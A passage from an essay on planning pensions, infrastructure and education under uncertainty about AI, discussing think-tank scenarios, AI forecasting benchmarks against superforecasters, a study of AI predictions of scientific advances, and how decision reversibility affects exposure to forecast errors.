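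They also set out the case against preparing too much for early AGI. Money spent on preparation can't be spent on other things, and badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued because of such rules. But if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready.

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives policymakers five scenarios to test their plans against. The scenarios vary by whether AI speeds up its own development or levels off, and by whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings and a list of the assumptions behind it.

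In "Plateau", for example, developers run short of good training data, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. One leading company then bets on a final, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investment collapses, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and hackers remove its safeguards and cause a wave of cyberattacks. In "Big AI", a few companies come to control the AI agents that everyone depends on.

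The think tank listed its assumptions, so readers can check them. "Plateau" was a reasonable scenario in 2025, but AI did not stall in 2026, so at least its dates are wrong. CFG also claims that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even today's AI will change work and culture. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute part of this forecast. The quieter ending of "Plateau" is fairly close to their view, so a government that wanted to test its plans against continuity could start there. The government would have to extend the scenario, because "Plateau" ends in 2029 and pension plans run to 2060.

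Both documents advise governments and neither is a plan that a government has adopted.

### What a better forecaster would be worth

Planners would need these methods less if AI could forecast well enough. The three pension plans illustrate what better forecasts could be worth. If p is 0.3, plan C has an expected cost of 19.5. Someone who knew the future would choose A under continuity and B under rupture, at an average cost of 3, so perfect foresight is worth 16.5. A forecaster who was right 80% of the time in either future would bring the average cost down to 14, a saving of 5.5, which is a third of the value of perfect foresight.

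AI has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating from them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same problem.

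*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a live contest. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been 20 points.

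Some of the bots' skill may come from market prices, because ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives the forecasters the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 had done worse than they would have by copying the price.

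These contests also cover a very short period. Metaculus scored its spring 2026 tournament on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench are skewed towards the shortest horizons.

### AI forecasts of scientific discoveries

The dispute about 2060 depends partly on future discoveries, which AI has been much worse at forecasting. Wu, Lu and colleagues, a team led from Oxford and Stanford, tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026). They turned 4,760 scientific advances made between January 2024 and March 2026 into 17,429 questions for six models. The questions asked whether an advance would happen, which approach would achieve it, how the model itself would solve the problem, and when the result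 would appear.

GPT-5.4 chose the right approach from four options 79% of the time, but correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time. No model scored above 53% on those yes-or-no questions, while always answering no would have scored 57%. All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors from four months to more than two years. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid painkillers in mice that appeared in December 2025. Letting models search for information from before their training cutoff helped, but most of the error in dates remained.

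The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on advances that its training data could have included, nearly the same as on later ones, so poor foresight can't fully explain its score. Many questions were slightly altered versions of a real finding, and the models may have been unable to tell the altered version from the real one.

The comparison with people is also limited. On 100 advances in AI, people judged feasibility correctly 73% of the time, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so 52.5% of the time. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. All six models in the study are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

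The lateness, at least, seems to persist. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

### Whether short-range skill survives a break

Lucas's warning about good short-term records applies to AI forecasters too. Suppose a relation breaks in one quarter out of 100, and an AI system gives a break a 2% chance every quarter because it can't tell when one is near. Its average Brier score is about 0.01, which is close to perfect. After the break, it can use the new figures to update its forecasts. But the pension authority, relying on a forecast for 2060, has to choose a plan before the figures arrive.

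Planners also get more use from a conditional forecast, such as what the wage share would be in 2060 if we taxed AI companies, than from a forecast of what it will be. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best people.

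Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Countries that tax AI companies in 2040 may be those where wages have already fallen, so the forecast could link the tax to low wages even if the tax didn't cause them. An AI system could try to separate correlation from causation by forecasting every combination of ten yes-or-no factors. That makes 1,024 cases, far too many for a human team, but nobody has established how well the method works.

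Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI understands causes. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real economy. But the rules stay the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI can forecast through a structural break. A harder version would change the rules halfway, for instance by making soldiers free to maintain, and measure how long the AI took to detect the change.

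In the meantime, AI could help long-range planners most by working fast. Every week, it could recalculate conditional errors and check signposts that an authority now reviews once a year. Planners would then be less likely to miss the trigger in plan C, even if the AI could not predict the timing of a break any better than people can.

### Choosing scenarios without trusting the model

In all these planning methods, people judge which futures are plausible by what they think causes what. If their causal model is about to fail, their list of scenarios may fail too.

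Planners can avoid part of this problem by starting from the point where the plan fails. The authority's limit of 80 for total wages came from the pension bill and the highest acceptable contribution rate, with no forecast about AI. Its planners can then ask whether any convincing model rules out total wages below 80. If none does, they have enough reason to prepare for such a fall, even without a model that predicts it.

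But planners who prepare for everything they can't exclude will run out of money. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that the argument from catastrophic risk can justify almost any amount of precaution. Planners need probabilities to decide what to prepare for, but these can be very rough. In the pension example, any probability between 0.18 and 0.56 leads to the same choice.

Planners also rely on the doubtful model when they estimate what their actions would achieve. The levy on all income works only if the tax office can still tax AI companies' profits, and Carvalho gave reasons to think it might not be able to. The costs in the table of plans are causal forecasts too. Comparing several futures makes a plan less dependent on any one causal model, but it still depends on some of them.

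A conceptual break is harder still. If planners reverse the assumption that the wage share will stay at 0.6, they get only other values of the wage share. Somebody has to imagine a world in which wages have lost their meaning. Dewar found that outsiders often spot what planners have missed, particularly when the planners show them a list labelled as all the important assumptions they could think of.

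### Which decisions depend on the dispute

The damage from choosing the wrong future depends largely on how long a mistake lasts:

loss = yearly cost of the mistake × (years to notice it + years to correct it) + cost of switching

A firm that rents an AI service on a one-year contract doesn't need a forecast for 2060, because it will notice within months if it chose badly and can leave at the end of the year. A finance ministry setting next year's budget doesn't need one either. Recent data and frequent revision are usually enough for both, as long as they don't make long commitments based on short-range forecasts.

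A long-range decision doesn't necessarily depend on the dispute. A water main may last for 80 years, but people will need water whether or not they have jobs, so the city mainly needs to know how many people will live there. A new commuter railway could last just as long, but its revenue depends on how many people still travel to an office. A city unsure about that could build a bus route first, or reserve the land for the railway and decide later. Either option would cost the city something if office work survived, as plan C does.

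The dispute matters a lot for pensions, because people contribute for 40 years and then can't go back and save more. The authority can make it matter less by changing what it promises. If it promises a fixed income, it bears the risk that wages' share of national income falls, while Sweden's rule leaves much of that risk with pensioners. Workers could also offset some of the risk by owning company stock, since profits' share of income rises when wages' share falls. People who earn too little to save would get little help from this, so a government might have to own the stock on their behalf.

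Education is harder to hedge. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will be 39 in 2060, with decades of work ahead if people still work as they do now. Reading and arithmetic seem worth teaching in either future, so the dispute matters most for long, specialised training. A student who enters medical school in 2026 may not qualify as a specialist until about 2040. Hospitals that had taken Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists would now be short of them, but hospitals that train as many as before could have too many if AI learns the whole job. Governments could reduce the harm from either mistake by shortening the specialised part of the training or making it easier for doctors to change specialism.
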